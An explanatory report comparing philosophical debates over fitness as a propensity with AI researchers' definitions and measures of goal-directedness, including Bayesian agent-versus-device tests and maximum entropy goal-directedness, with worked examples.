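# Defining AI goal-directedness as a disposition: lessons from the debate over biological fitness

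## What does it mean to call goal-directedness a disposition, and why compare it with fitness?

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour aims at some outcome, whether or not the system reaches it. A hunting falcon is goal-directed and so, on many accounts, are a thermostat and a heat-seeking missile. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) apply the term to systems that pursue a result persistently, and under several of their definitions, a system has a goal when it is disposed to bring about a certain outcome across varied conditions. Biological fitness has also been defined as a disposition, and that definition has been debated for longer. Since the 1970s, many philosophers of biology have held that an organism's fitness is its propensity to survive and reproduce in a given environment, however many offspring it actually leaves. Critics have asked ever since how anyone could measure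 this propensity and which environments count, and both questions also apply to the AI definitions.

### Dispositions and propensities

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. Salt, for example, is soluble, which means that it would dissolve if put in water. Contact with water is the trigger of this disposition, and dissolving is its manifestation. Salt dissolves because it is a lattice of charged ions that water molecules can pull apart, and philosophers call this structure the basis of the disposition.

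A disposition can exist without ever showing itself. A wine glass that stays wrapped in a cupboard and never breaks is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Someone who watched only that glass would never see it break, but they could still learn that it was fragile by dropping other glasses of the same make or by studying what it is made of.

Some dispositions are probabilistic, and these are usually called propensities. For example, a weighted coin may have a propensity to land heads with probability 0.7. A toss triggers the propensity, but the weighting fixes only how likely each of the two results is. If the coin is tossed ten times, there is about a one in twenty chance that it will land heads four times or fewer. The coin is just as biased when this happens, so the observed frequency is evidence of the propensity but is sometimes misleading.

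On the propensity interpretation, fitness is a disposition like a coin's tendency to land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes it as a "garden-variety" dispositional concept like "magnetic" or "fragile", except that it is probabilistic. An organism can have a propensity to leave many offspring and, through bad luck, leave none. The number it does leave is its realised fitness. Defenders of the view distinguished this number from the propensity to answer the charge that "the survival of the fittest" is a tautology.

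### Torpedoes, falcons and thermostats

Much of the modern discussion of goal-directedness goes back to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. The device was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts that the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state of affairs and another.

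With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the two men turned this into a general account. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified behaviour by inputs and outputs alone, ignoring the object's internal structure. It defined behaviour as purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock was designed for a purpose but doesn't qualify, because its movement has no final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, since its owner can fire it at random. In a purposeful machine, signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. The three admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". The words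 "may be interpreted" don't specify who interprets the behaviour or on what evidence.

Later philosophers tried to put testable conditions in the interpreter's place. One was plasticity, a concept that Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, takes from a work that R. B. Braithwaite published in 1947. Ernest Nagel, the best-known defender of this approach, paired it with persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives compact versions of both:

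- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated.

Tugby's falcon meets both conditions. Wherever it starts in a grassy field, it flies towards nearby prey, and it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something blocks the way. A thermostat meets them on a much smaller scale. It brings a room to 20 degrees from 15 or from 18, and it keeps the heating on for longer when someone opens a window, though it will fail to reach 20 degrees if the window is wide enough and the night cold enough.

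Some odd cases meet the conditions. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and after a nudge it rolls back. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed, so he added a requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that result from simple physical law. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure. Nagel's clear example of goal-directedness was the regulation of the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent.

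A thermostat does nothing all day if the room happens to stay at 20 degrees, but it is still a thermostat. So plasticity and persistence are more naturally defined by what a system would do if conditions changed, for example if the temperature fell, than by what it actually does. Goal-directedness then has the same form as fragility. (A simple definition of this kind runs into problems when something interferes just as the conditions change.) Tugby points out that the philosophers Christopher Boorse and R. J. Faber had already read Nagel's theory as dispositional. He explores the idea that goal-directedness simply is a disposition of complex systems, one that is plastic and persistent. On this view it comes in degrees, as fragility does, and someone has to decide how plastic and persistent a disposition must be before it counts. Tugby concedes that most dispositions, perhaps all, would qualify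 if the threshold were low.

### Why AI researchers want a definition

A developer observes an AI system in training and in a finite number of tests, then releases it into situations that neither included. Its past behaviour does not settle what it will do there, but knowing its goal would help predict it. If a delivery robot is disposed to get parcels to the right door, one can predict that it will find another route when the usual street is closed, even if no test included a closed street. Knowing the goal would be even more useful if it were harmful, because the developer wants to know about it before the triggering conditions arise.

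*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reported that the evidence for goal-directedness was harder to review because the concept was unclear. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) calls goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI and proposes a formal measure of it.

A behavioural definition considers only what a system does across a range of situations and whether assuming it has a goal predicts that behaviour well. A mechanistic definition requires something inside the system that produces the behaviour, such as a representation of the goal or a search through possible plans. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems in the assumptions behind both and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* shows that Nagel raised a similar doubt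 decades earlier. It quotes him calling it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis in how the systems are organised. Okasha, however, reads Nagel as taking that objectivity for granted.

### How the two concepts line up

Fitness and AI goals match fairly well when both are described as dispositions. The fitness column below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia. The row-by-row pairing with AI goals is this report's inference and does not come from the literature on fitness.

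| | Fitness | Goal-directedness of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | An organism in an environment (for some authors, a trait) | A trained system, or its policy: the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation |
| Trigger | Life in that environment | Situations in which the system can act |
| Manifestation | Survival and reproduction | Behaviour that brings about a certain outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances |
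| Measure | Expected number of offspring, with corrections | For example, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) |
| Evidence | Offspring counts among similar organisms | Behaviour in training, tests and use |
| Basis | The organism's physical traits and their relation to the environment | The network's weights and the computation they carry out |

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines a measure called MEG. It starts from a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system is said to prefer. MEG measures how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues this utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

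The trigger row fits the simple examples least well. Dropping a glass is a single event, whereas an organism interacts with its environment all its life and an AI system encounters a series of different situations. Definitions of fitness and goal-directedness therefore need to specify which circumstances count, which a definition of solubility in water hardly needs to do. The bearer is also unsettled in both columns. The philosopher Elliott Sober, among others, assigns fitness to populations or traits rather than to individual organisms. In AI, the same network can behave differently when given other instructions or tools, so the goal might belong to the network alone or to the whole system, including its instructions and tools.

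An old dispute shows why the evidence for goal-directedness should be kept separate from its basis, though the two are easy to confuse. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it. Nagel objected that observers judge processes to be goal-directed without seeing the program. Okasha finds this objection unconvincing, because how people can tell that something has a property is a different question from what it is to have the property. Similarly, a researcher can define an AI system's goal by its internal computation and still rely mostly on behavioural tests to find out what the goal is.

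### The goal has to be identified first

The columns differ most in the manifestation row. Every organism's fitness is a propensity for the same thing. Biologists disagree about how to count offspring and over how many generations, but they do not have to discover what fitness is a propensity *for* in each species. Once the organism and environment are given, only the degree of fitness remains to be determined. A definition of goal-directedness has to specify the outcome as well as the degree, and it cannot leave the outcome until later, because plasticity and persistence are always relative to one. For example, a falcon's flight is persistent with respect to catching prey and haphazard with respect to flying north.

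Okasha uses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright to show how hard it can be to identify the outcome a behaviour is directed at. Certain freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. According to Wright, the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology (the benefit is more likely escape from predators) but accepts that a behaviour's goal and function can differ even when they occur together. In an ordinary lake, the movement therefore appears to be directed as much at whatever varies with light as at light itself. Wright's way of telling them apart was to experiment with artificial lamps, which break the connection between the two.

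If two outcomes always occur together in an AI system's training, its record fits either goal. The two goals would lead to different behavior only in conditions that the record does not include, and those are the conditions the developer was asking about. Fitness has no equivalent problem. An organism's propensity to reproduce may be very hard to estimate, but we already know that reproduction is the outcome to measure. The fitness debate is therefore most useful on probabilities, measurement and environments, and offers rather little on how to find out which goal a system has.

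### Who has made the comparison

Tugby draws his lessons for goal-directedness from the general debate over dispositions, which uses examples such as live wires and fragile dishes, rather than from the debate over fitness. He argues that Nagel's critics found much the same counterexamples at least a decade before philosophers of dispositions did, and that the literature had overlooked the parallel.

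Fitness does appear in writing about AI, but in a different role. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the word for the degree to which an AI system propagates, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models how fitness changes when AI systems design their own successors. Both works are about which systems spread, and a system can spread because customers like it, regardless of what goals it has, if any. Okasha describes another use, in which evolutionary biologists treat an organism as if it were an agent whose overall goal is to maximise its fitness. Here fitness is the goal attributed to the organism, rather than a model of what it means to have a goal.

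The nearest precedent concerns biological functions. In *Functions*, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter (1987) started from the fact that we describe a present structure's function by a future event that may never happen. A bee's sting has a clear function, for example, though most bees never use theirs. Bigelow and Pargetter took the analysis of fitness as their "precedent". On that analysis, an organism has its fitness even if it fails to survive, just as a fragile object is fragile even if it never breaks. They proposed that a trait has a function when it gives the creature a survival-enhancing propensity. They defined this propensity relative to the creature's natural habitat, and accepted that the term "natural habitat" becomes vague when the habitat has just changed.

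Bigelow and Pargetter also raised a difficult case for their own proposal. The sound of the heartbeat helps doctors diagnose disease and so favours survival, but alerting doctors does not seem to be its function. They replied that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping, and that a more careful formulation might exclude such effects. Definitions of goals have the same problem with by-products. For example, a cleaning robot is disposed to wear out the carpet wherever in the room it starts. Requiring persistence handles this case better than anything in their proposal, because the robot does not compensate when its owner lays a tougher carpet.

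Mitchell (1995), in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, objected that the propensity account fails to address what functions are supposed to explain. On the etiological theory, which she defends, a trait's function explains why the trait is there, because selection favoured the trait for an effect it had in the past and organisms passed it on as a result. A present propensity leaves that history out. The objection has less force against a dispositional account of AI goals, since researchers mainly want to know what a system will do next, and a forward-looking property suits that purpose. It would still apply if someone cited a system's goal to explain why training had produced that system.

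## How did the propensity interpretation answer the charge that fitness is a tautology?

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin adopted it in later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. Ronald Brady's *Dogma and Doubt* quotes Darwin calling the phrase "more accurate" than "natural selection" and sometimes equally convenient. Critics of the theory later objected that biologists define the fittest organisms as those that leave the most offspring, so "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive.

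### The charge

Suppose dark moths become more common than pale ones in a wood with dark trees, and a biologist explains the change by saying the dark moths were fitter. If the biologist defines "fitter" as leaving more offspring, the explanation becomes "the dark moths left more offspring because they left more offspring".

Under this definition, the general principle that fitter organisms leave more offspring is a tautology. It is true by the meanings of its words, so no observation could count against it. Each particular explanation also becomes circular, because it cites the fact it should explain. A better definition might fix the circular explanations but leave the principle a tautology, and some philosophers think this is what happened.

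Biologists had invited the charge by defining the fittest organisms as those that reproduce the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). A 1958 textbook by Sinnott, Dunn and Dobzhansky described the fittest as "nothing more remarkable than the producer of the greatest number" of children and grandchildren. According to Evolving Thoughts' *The tautology problem*, this was the first apparent statement of the tautology claim, but the three biologists wanted to stop people from misusing Darwin's language for political ends, not to criticise the theory. Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness: Philosophical Problems*, trace the argument back further, to a book that Samuel Butler published in 1879.

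Philosophers took up the tautology charge in earnest in the 1960s. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (Kimbrough, 1980) cites nine authors in connection with the suspicion that evolutionary theory lacks empirical content, among them J. J. C. Smart (1963) and A. R. Manser (1965). Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and at first he thought natural selection failed this test. The journalist Tom Bethell brought the argument to a wider public in *Harper's Magazine* in 1976, and creationists still use it.

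### The identical twins

Another reason to reject realised fitness has nothing to do with tautology. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven described identical twins who differ in how well they survive and reproduce. In the version that most later authors use, lightning kills one twin before she has any children, while the other has several. The twins have the same genes, bodies and surroundings, so it seems odd to say that one was much fitter than the other. But their realised fitness differs, so fitness cannot be realised fitness. The natural conclusion is that the twins were equally able to survive and reproduce, and one had bad luck.

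Sober (2019), in *Fitness and the Twins*, accepts the conclusion but disputes the premise that the twins are equally fit. If one twin had been on a mountaintop and the other in the valley, we might well say they differed in fitness because they were living in different places. Even twins standing shoulder to shoulder are in slightly different places, which may have given them different chances of being hit. Scriven said this difference in location does not count, but he did not explain why. Sober sees no reason to call the twins either equal or unequal in fitness. In his view, evolutionary theory concerns the fitness of traits, such as running fast, and does not need to assign a fitness to each individual.

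One could try to save realised fitness in the same way. Byerly (1986), in *Fitness As a Function*, defines fitness as the actual rate at which a genotype increases, and applies it to individuals only as members of that genotype. The twins then have the same fitness, and the definition doesn't need to mention abilities or luck. But chance can affect a whole group as well as one individual. If a fire happens to kill most carriers of one genotype, the other will increase faster even if it gives its carriers no advantage.

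Biologists call such chance changes drift and distinguish them from selection. Sober replaces the twins argument with one based on this distinction. Selection acts on a trait only when the trait and its alternatives differ in fitness. Drift can occur without such a difference, and it can leave the bearers of one trait with more offspring on average. So a trait's fitness is not the average number of offspring its bearers actually leave. This argument is better than the twins argument because it does not depend on intuitions about whether two individuals share an environment. Ramsey and Pence likewise point out that anyone who equates fitness with reproductive outcomes can no longer contrast fitness with drift.

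### Why not define fitness by physical traits, or leave it undefined?

Defining fitness by traits such as strength, speed or good camouflage, without mentioning offspring, would avoid the circle, but the definition would have to be an endless list, with a different entry for each kind of organism in each environment. Although the claim that faster animals leave more offspring is not a tautology, it is often false. Speed helps a zebra but does little for a barnacle, and a moth's dark wings hide it on dark bark and expose it on pale bark. Cooper (1988), in *Fitness and Explanation*, repeats Sober's point that it would be surprising if the fitness of a cockroach and that of a zebra had the same physical basis.

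Each trait on the list helps its bearer to survive and reproduce, but a definition that relies on this shared feature again defines fitness in terms of reproduction. The same difficulty arises for a more abstract proposal, on which one organism is fitter than another if its traits better solve the "design problems" that the environment sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the notion of a design problem is vague, and that, taken literally, every such problem is relative to the overall objective of leaving more descendants. There are also probably too many of these problems to count, so nobody could add up an organism's performance on all of them.

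Mary Williams took another route in 1970, when she set out the theory of natural selection as a system of axioms and left fitness as a primitive term, which the theory uses without defining, much as geometry can use "point". The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg later defended this approach with her. If the theory does not define "fitter" as "leaves more offspring" or as anything else, the principle linking fitness to reproduction does not follow from a definition and can serve as a law of nature.

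With this move, the theory no longer tells us what fitness is, so a biologist who wants to know whether the dark moths are fitter needs another account of what to measure. Cooper, who calls the move "somewhat unhelpful", quotes Sober's doubt that it even removes the tautology. A term without a definition can still appear in sentences that we know to be true without looking at the world, so the original problem might remain.

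### Fitness as an ability

Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) defined fitness by the offspring an organism is disposed to leave, rather than the offspring it actually leaves. Brandon called this disposition "adaptedness" and kept "fitness" for actual reproductive success. Mills and Beatty used "fitness" for the disposition itself, and most philosophers have followed them.

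Mills and Beatty modelled their account of fitness on solubility. We can explain why a lump of salt dissolved by saying that it was soluble and that someone put it in water. Similarly, on their account, an organism's traits give it a certain ability to survive and reproduce, and its environment acts as the trigger.

An explanation of this kind also assumes that nothing interferes. Salt coated in wax may stay whole in water, but it is still soluble. Mills and Beatty therefore exclude disasters such as forest fires, and anything else that kills some organisms and spares others regardless of their physical differences. This exclusion covers the lightning that struck one twin.

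If biologists excluded an event as interference only after seeing that the supposedly fitter organisms had done badly, no result could count against a claim about fitness, and the theory would be as empty as its critics had said. Sober also argues that if the dead twin was unlucky, the surviving twin was lucky that the lightning missed her, and every organism that has ever lived was lucky or unlucky in some similar way. Discarding every life history that luck had influenced would therefore leave biologists with no data.

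Mills and Beatty gave separate definitions for individuals and for types:

- The fitness of an individual organism in an environment is the number of offspring it is expected to leave there.
- The fitness of a type, such as dark moths, is the average fitness of the individuals that belong to it.

The expected number of offspring is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If a bird has a 0.5 probability of leaving no chicks, 0.3 of leaving two and 0.2 of leaving five, its fitness is (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.6, however many chicks it actually leaves. The theory needs the definition to cover types because selection changes how common different types are in a population. Biologists have found cases in which this average is a poor guide to which type will spread.

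### How the claim becomes empirical

Under the new definition, a biologist who says that the fittest moths in a wood are leaving the most offspring could be wrong. Mills and Beatty compared the statement with "the soluble substance is dissolving", which is false of salt in a dry jar. Suppose that each of five dark moths has a 0.6 probability of surviving the summer and each of five pale moths has a 0.4 probability, all independently. The dark moths are fitter in terms of survival, but there is about a one in six chance that more pale moths than dark ones will survive. A biologist who finds that more of the fitter moths survived has therefore learned something about that summer that doesn't follow from the definition of fitness.

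Distinguishing ability from outcome also keeps particular explanations from being circular. A biologist who says that the dark moths left more offspring because they were fitter is attributing the result to a difference in ability, rather than to chance, such as a fire that happened to miss the dark moths. This explanation could be false, and the biologist can test it, for example by releasing more moths of both colours and seeing which survive.

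The propensity interpretation answers the charge of circularity by distinguishing having an ability from exercising it. Byerly argues that this answer does not depend on probability. If an organism's genes and environment fixed the exact number of its offspring, he writes, the basic tautology problem would be essentially unchanged. Salt, for example, dissolves in water quite reliably, but its solubility is still different from its dissolving. Probabilities do explain how the fittest can lose even without interference, since only a probabilistic disposition can fail to show itself in the right conditions.

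The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a more general defence, that a property can explain something even if we can't define the property without mentioning its causes or effects. Critics had assumed otherwise, but few scientific terms would meet their requirement. "Magnetic" means roughly "disposed to attract iron", and magnetism still explains why iron filings move towards a magnet. The Encyclopedia points out that the logical positivists tried and failed to give theoretical terms an empirical meaning independent of their role in explanations.

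### What the reply does not rescue

C. Kenneth Waters argued in 1986 that Mills and Beatty had shown that Darwinian explanations are not circular, but had left the critics' main objection standing. The critics held that "survival of the fittest", taken as a general principle, is either true by definition or impossible to test. Fitter organisms sometimes leave fewer offspring, so on the propensity interpretation the principle has to be that if one organism is fitter than another in an environment they share, it will probably leave more offspring there.

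As Cooper shows, substituting the definition of "fitter" turns the principle into the claim that if one organism has a higher expected number of offspring than another, it will probably leave more. This is roughly what "expected number" means, so we need no biology to accept it. Waters was therefore right about the general principle, which is still close to true by definition, although the statement about the moths in one wood can be false.

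Waters did not think that this damaged Darwin's theory, because the critics were also wrong to suppose that the theory contained only the principle. It includes the claim that some organisms are fitter than others, and once we know which ones, we infer that they are likely to leave more offspring. He thought this inference needed no special principle, and he proposed dropping the principle from the theory. Chemists, similarly, have no use for a law that soluble things tend to dissolve. A reply in the same journal objected that biologists use the principle to explain and discover things, and that it unifies the theory.

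Brandon conceded that the principle has no biological content of its own but still called it the most important part of the theory. He and Beatty argued in 1984 that the content comes from applying it in specific models of which organisms are fitter in a given place and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Popper similarly came to regard natural selection as a respectable organising principle for biology, though an untestable one. These arguments don't make "survival of the fittest" a law of nature, but they do make the tautology harmless, because the testable claims are in the specific models.

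### Opium and the "dormitive virtue"

An explanation can avoid circularity and still explain very little. Molière mocks such an explanation in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Byerly doesn't mention the play, but he makes the same complaint about the propensity interpretation. He writes that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving in any interesting sense, and that "at best it points to an explanation". By this reasoning, a propensity to leave offspring hardly explains why an organism left them.

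The candidate's answer does convey some information, however. It attributes the patient's sleep to the opium, when the cause might have been exhaustion or his own expectations. It also implies that opium would have a similar effect on other people, which a doctor can check. Most importantly, it gives chemists a reason to look for the cause in the opium itself. In the nineteenth century they isolated morphine from opium, and later researchers found the brain receptors on which morphine acts. The joke works because the candidate treats naming the power as a complete explanation.

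Cooper argues that this defence is limited because a disposition can explain only to the extent that we understand its basis, meaning the causal factors that give the organism the disposition. He imagines a rare type of organism that has a high propensity to take over its population but dies out instead. The propensity did not cause the extinction, and it is hard to see how it could explain the extinction. When a disposition does show itself, he suggests, the explanation lies in its basis, because those factors also produce the behaviour.

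This applies well to the moths. A biologist who knows only that the dark moths are fitter knows little more than Molière's candidate. A biologist who also knows that birds hunt by sight, and that pale wings stand out against dark bark, can explain the change and predict that it will reverse if the bark grows paler. But wing colour and predation by birds then seem to explain the whole change, which raises the question of what the word "fitter" adds.

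Byerly answers that it adds nothing, at least when it stands for an overall propensity. He would write the growth rate of a genotype as a function:

f = (dN/dt)/N = F(N, A, E)

Here N is the number of organisms with the genotype, dN/dt is its rate of change, A is the properties that help them survive and reproduce, and E is features of the environment. Evolutionary biologists explain f by finding out how it depends on A and E, and Byerly sees no need for a further propensity between these variables and the result. He accepts that nobody has found a way to combine the adaptive properties in A into one overall measure. His approach therefore explains particular cases but not what a fit cockroach and a fit zebra have in common.

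Rosenberg thought that we could not learn this from the propensity interpretation either. He argued that if fitness has a different physical basis in every species, then "fitness" is only a placeholder that biologists fill in differently each time. Sober granted, in a passage Cooper quotes, that the physical basis explains just as much as fitness does in any single selection process, but he held that fitness helps explain what physically different processes share. Cooper mentions one of Sober's examples, R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species produce about as many males as females. When one sex is rarer, its members leave more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren. The argument applies to many species whose bodies and habits have little in common. This is the best reason for keeping a general concept of fitness, although Cooper notes that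 Sober still needed to explain what makes such non-physical regularities explanatory.

Comparing fitness to solubility also makes fitness seem easier to study than it is, because chemists can study the basis of solubility fairly easily. Sober once thought that fitness was just as accessible but later changed his mind. We can often judge that a coin is probably fair from its symmetry, without tossing it. An organism has far too many relevant traits for anyone to judge its fitness by examining its body, although biologists can estimate the fitness of a trait by averaging over the many organisms that share it. Fitness also differs from solubility because it depends on the environment in which the organism actually lives, whereas salt is soluble in water whether or not it ever gets wet.

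Biologists need to study the basis of fitness in practice when offspring counts differ from what they expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which past counts suggest that two populations will leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the next generation shows 5 to 5. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the difference due to chance. Earlier counts cannot settle which, because chance may have produced them too. The Encyclopedia concludes that biologists need some way to learn about differences in fitness other than counting offspring, which in practice means studying how the organisms' traits help them in their environment. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, argues that the propensity interpretation does solve the circularity problem, and includes this requirement in the definition by describing fitness as a probabilistic ability "based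 on heritable physical traits".

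## How do AI researchers define goal-directedness?

Most formal definitions of goal-directedness in AI go back to an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. For example, we have no hope of working out a Go program's next move from its millions of weights, but we can easily predict that it will play to win. Dennett called this way of predicting the "intentional stance" and contrasted it with the "physical stance", which relies on what a thing is made of and on the laws of physics. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because we can use Newton's laws to predict the stone's path as well as the fact that it will reach the ground, which is all we could predict by saying that it wants to get there.

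Between 2018 and 2024, researchers turned Dennett's idea into several formal definitions, which later work applies, revises or tries to replace. These researchers wrote about prediction and causation rather than dispositions, but each definition has something that acts as a trigger, a manifestation and a measure.

### Goal or reflex?

One approach treats a goal and a reflex as rival explanations of the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead", and an "agent" by a goal that its actions serve. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well, because "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees".

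To decide other cases, they calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were an agent, averaging over a list of possible goals. They then do the same for devices, averaging over a list of possible rules. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour for an agent and D is its probability for a device.

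The researchers tested this on paths they had made themselves, rather than paths from an AI system, through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They defined a device as something that could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, and an agent as something that headed for one of the balloons but made mistakes at an unknown rate. Running in circles for 25 steps was over 200 million times more probable for a device than for an agent, while a direct run to the magenta balloon was about 900 times more probable for an agent. A meandering route to the blue balloon took 66 steps instead of 36 but was still classified as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach at all. Turning at every wall was classified as a device's behaviour, although an onlooker might say that the system wanted to avoid walls.

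Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent explanation was much more probable when the list of agents included some that changed goals, but the device explanation was more probable when every agent had to keep one goal. The result therefore depends on which explanations the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

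In this account, the trigger is whatever the system meets on its path, the manifestation is a path that pursuing some goal would make likely, and the measure is a probability. However, the calculation uses only the path the system actually took, so two systems that would behave quite differently elsewhere get the same score if they take the same path here. This makes the account closer to realised fitness than to a propensity.

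### From a goal to a prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also starts from Dennett, but its measure, MEG, compares the goal with pure chance instead of a reflex. The calculation begins with a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly influence which, and the probabilities that connect them.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right one. The mouse sees the cheese and moves left or right. A researcher models this with three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's movement, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The position influences the movement, and together they determine the outcome. The researcher then supposes that the movement is a decision and that it serves a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

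The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese must allow for mistakes, since otherwise one wrong turn would refute it. The researcher therefore considers every average utility that a mouse could achieve in this setting. For each one, there is a policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest possible entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. By using these policies to predict the mouse's behaviour, the researcher assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does.

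For a single decision, these maximum-entropy policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β represents how reliably the mouse serves the goal. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches the cheese more consistently. If β is negative, the mouse tends to move away from the cheese.

The last step is to find the policy in this set that best predicts what the mouse does, and to compare it with a random guess:

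MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy and U is the utility function. The maximum is over the maximum-entropy policies m for U. For each decision, s is what the mouse observes, d is what it does, and n is the number of actions available to it. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the mouse follows π.

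### A mouse that finds the cheese nine times in ten

Now suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy policy that predicts it best also goes there 90 per cent of the time, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual move is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33

A random guess scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, about 0.37 nats, is the mouse's MEG (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). It equals ln 2 minus the entropy of a 90:10 choice. Overrating or underrating the mouse would make the prediction worse. A policy that goes to the cheese 99 per cent of the time would score only 0.22 nats above the random guess, and one that goes there 60 per cent of the time would score 0.14 above it.

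| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

As the bottom rows show, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defends this in a footnote, arguing that the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. For readers who dislike this result, the footnote suggests making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. Without that change, a system that reliably answers yes-or-no questions wrongly would get the highest score for being directed at answering them correctly.

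MEG's definition also implies that doubling every utility, or adding ten to all of them, leaves the score unchanged. The score is never below zero, and its maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each. A task with twenty decisions and four options each therefore allows a score of up to about 27.7, compared with 0.69 for the mouse. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. If there is no cheese in the maze, every mouse scores zero, however hungry. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour in the empty maze counts as equally directed at cheese.

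When MEG is treated as a disposition, the trigger is seeing the cheese. The manifestation is movement that can be predicted by assuming the mouse pursues cheese with some level of success, and the measure is how much that assumption improves prediction. MEG is defined in terms of the mouse's policy, not any particular set of moves. A researcher who has only records of past runs can estimate the score by averaging over them, much as a biologist estimates expected offspring from counts of actual offspring.

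### When nobody knows the goal

A researcher often suspects that a system is pursuing a goal but doesn't know which one. For example, a content recommender might be trying to shift its users' preferences in an unknown direction. In such cases, the researcher calculates MEG for every utility function in a set and takes the highest score. In the mouse example, there are only three functions to try, because the mouse can prefer having the cheese, prefer not having it, or be indifferent.

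The set of candidate utility functions must not be too broad. For any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it does, and the system will get the maximum score. Measuring how far a language model is directed at producing the text it produces would therefore tell us little. The researcher has to choose outcomes other than the system's own actions, and might leave out the one that matters.

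It is also hard to distinguish a means from an end using MEG. Suppose the mouse's actions today affect how well it eats next week only through the food it will have tomorrow. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that the mouse must then score at least as high for tomorrow's food as for next week's. Researchers can therefore get evidence without waiting a week, but they can't tell from the score that tomorrow's food was only a means.

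The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row, while a wind pushes it up one square 30 per cent of the time. It gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The researchers calculated MEG both for this reward and for an unknown utility function, which they represented with a small neural network and adjusted until it predicted the agent's behaviour as well as possible.

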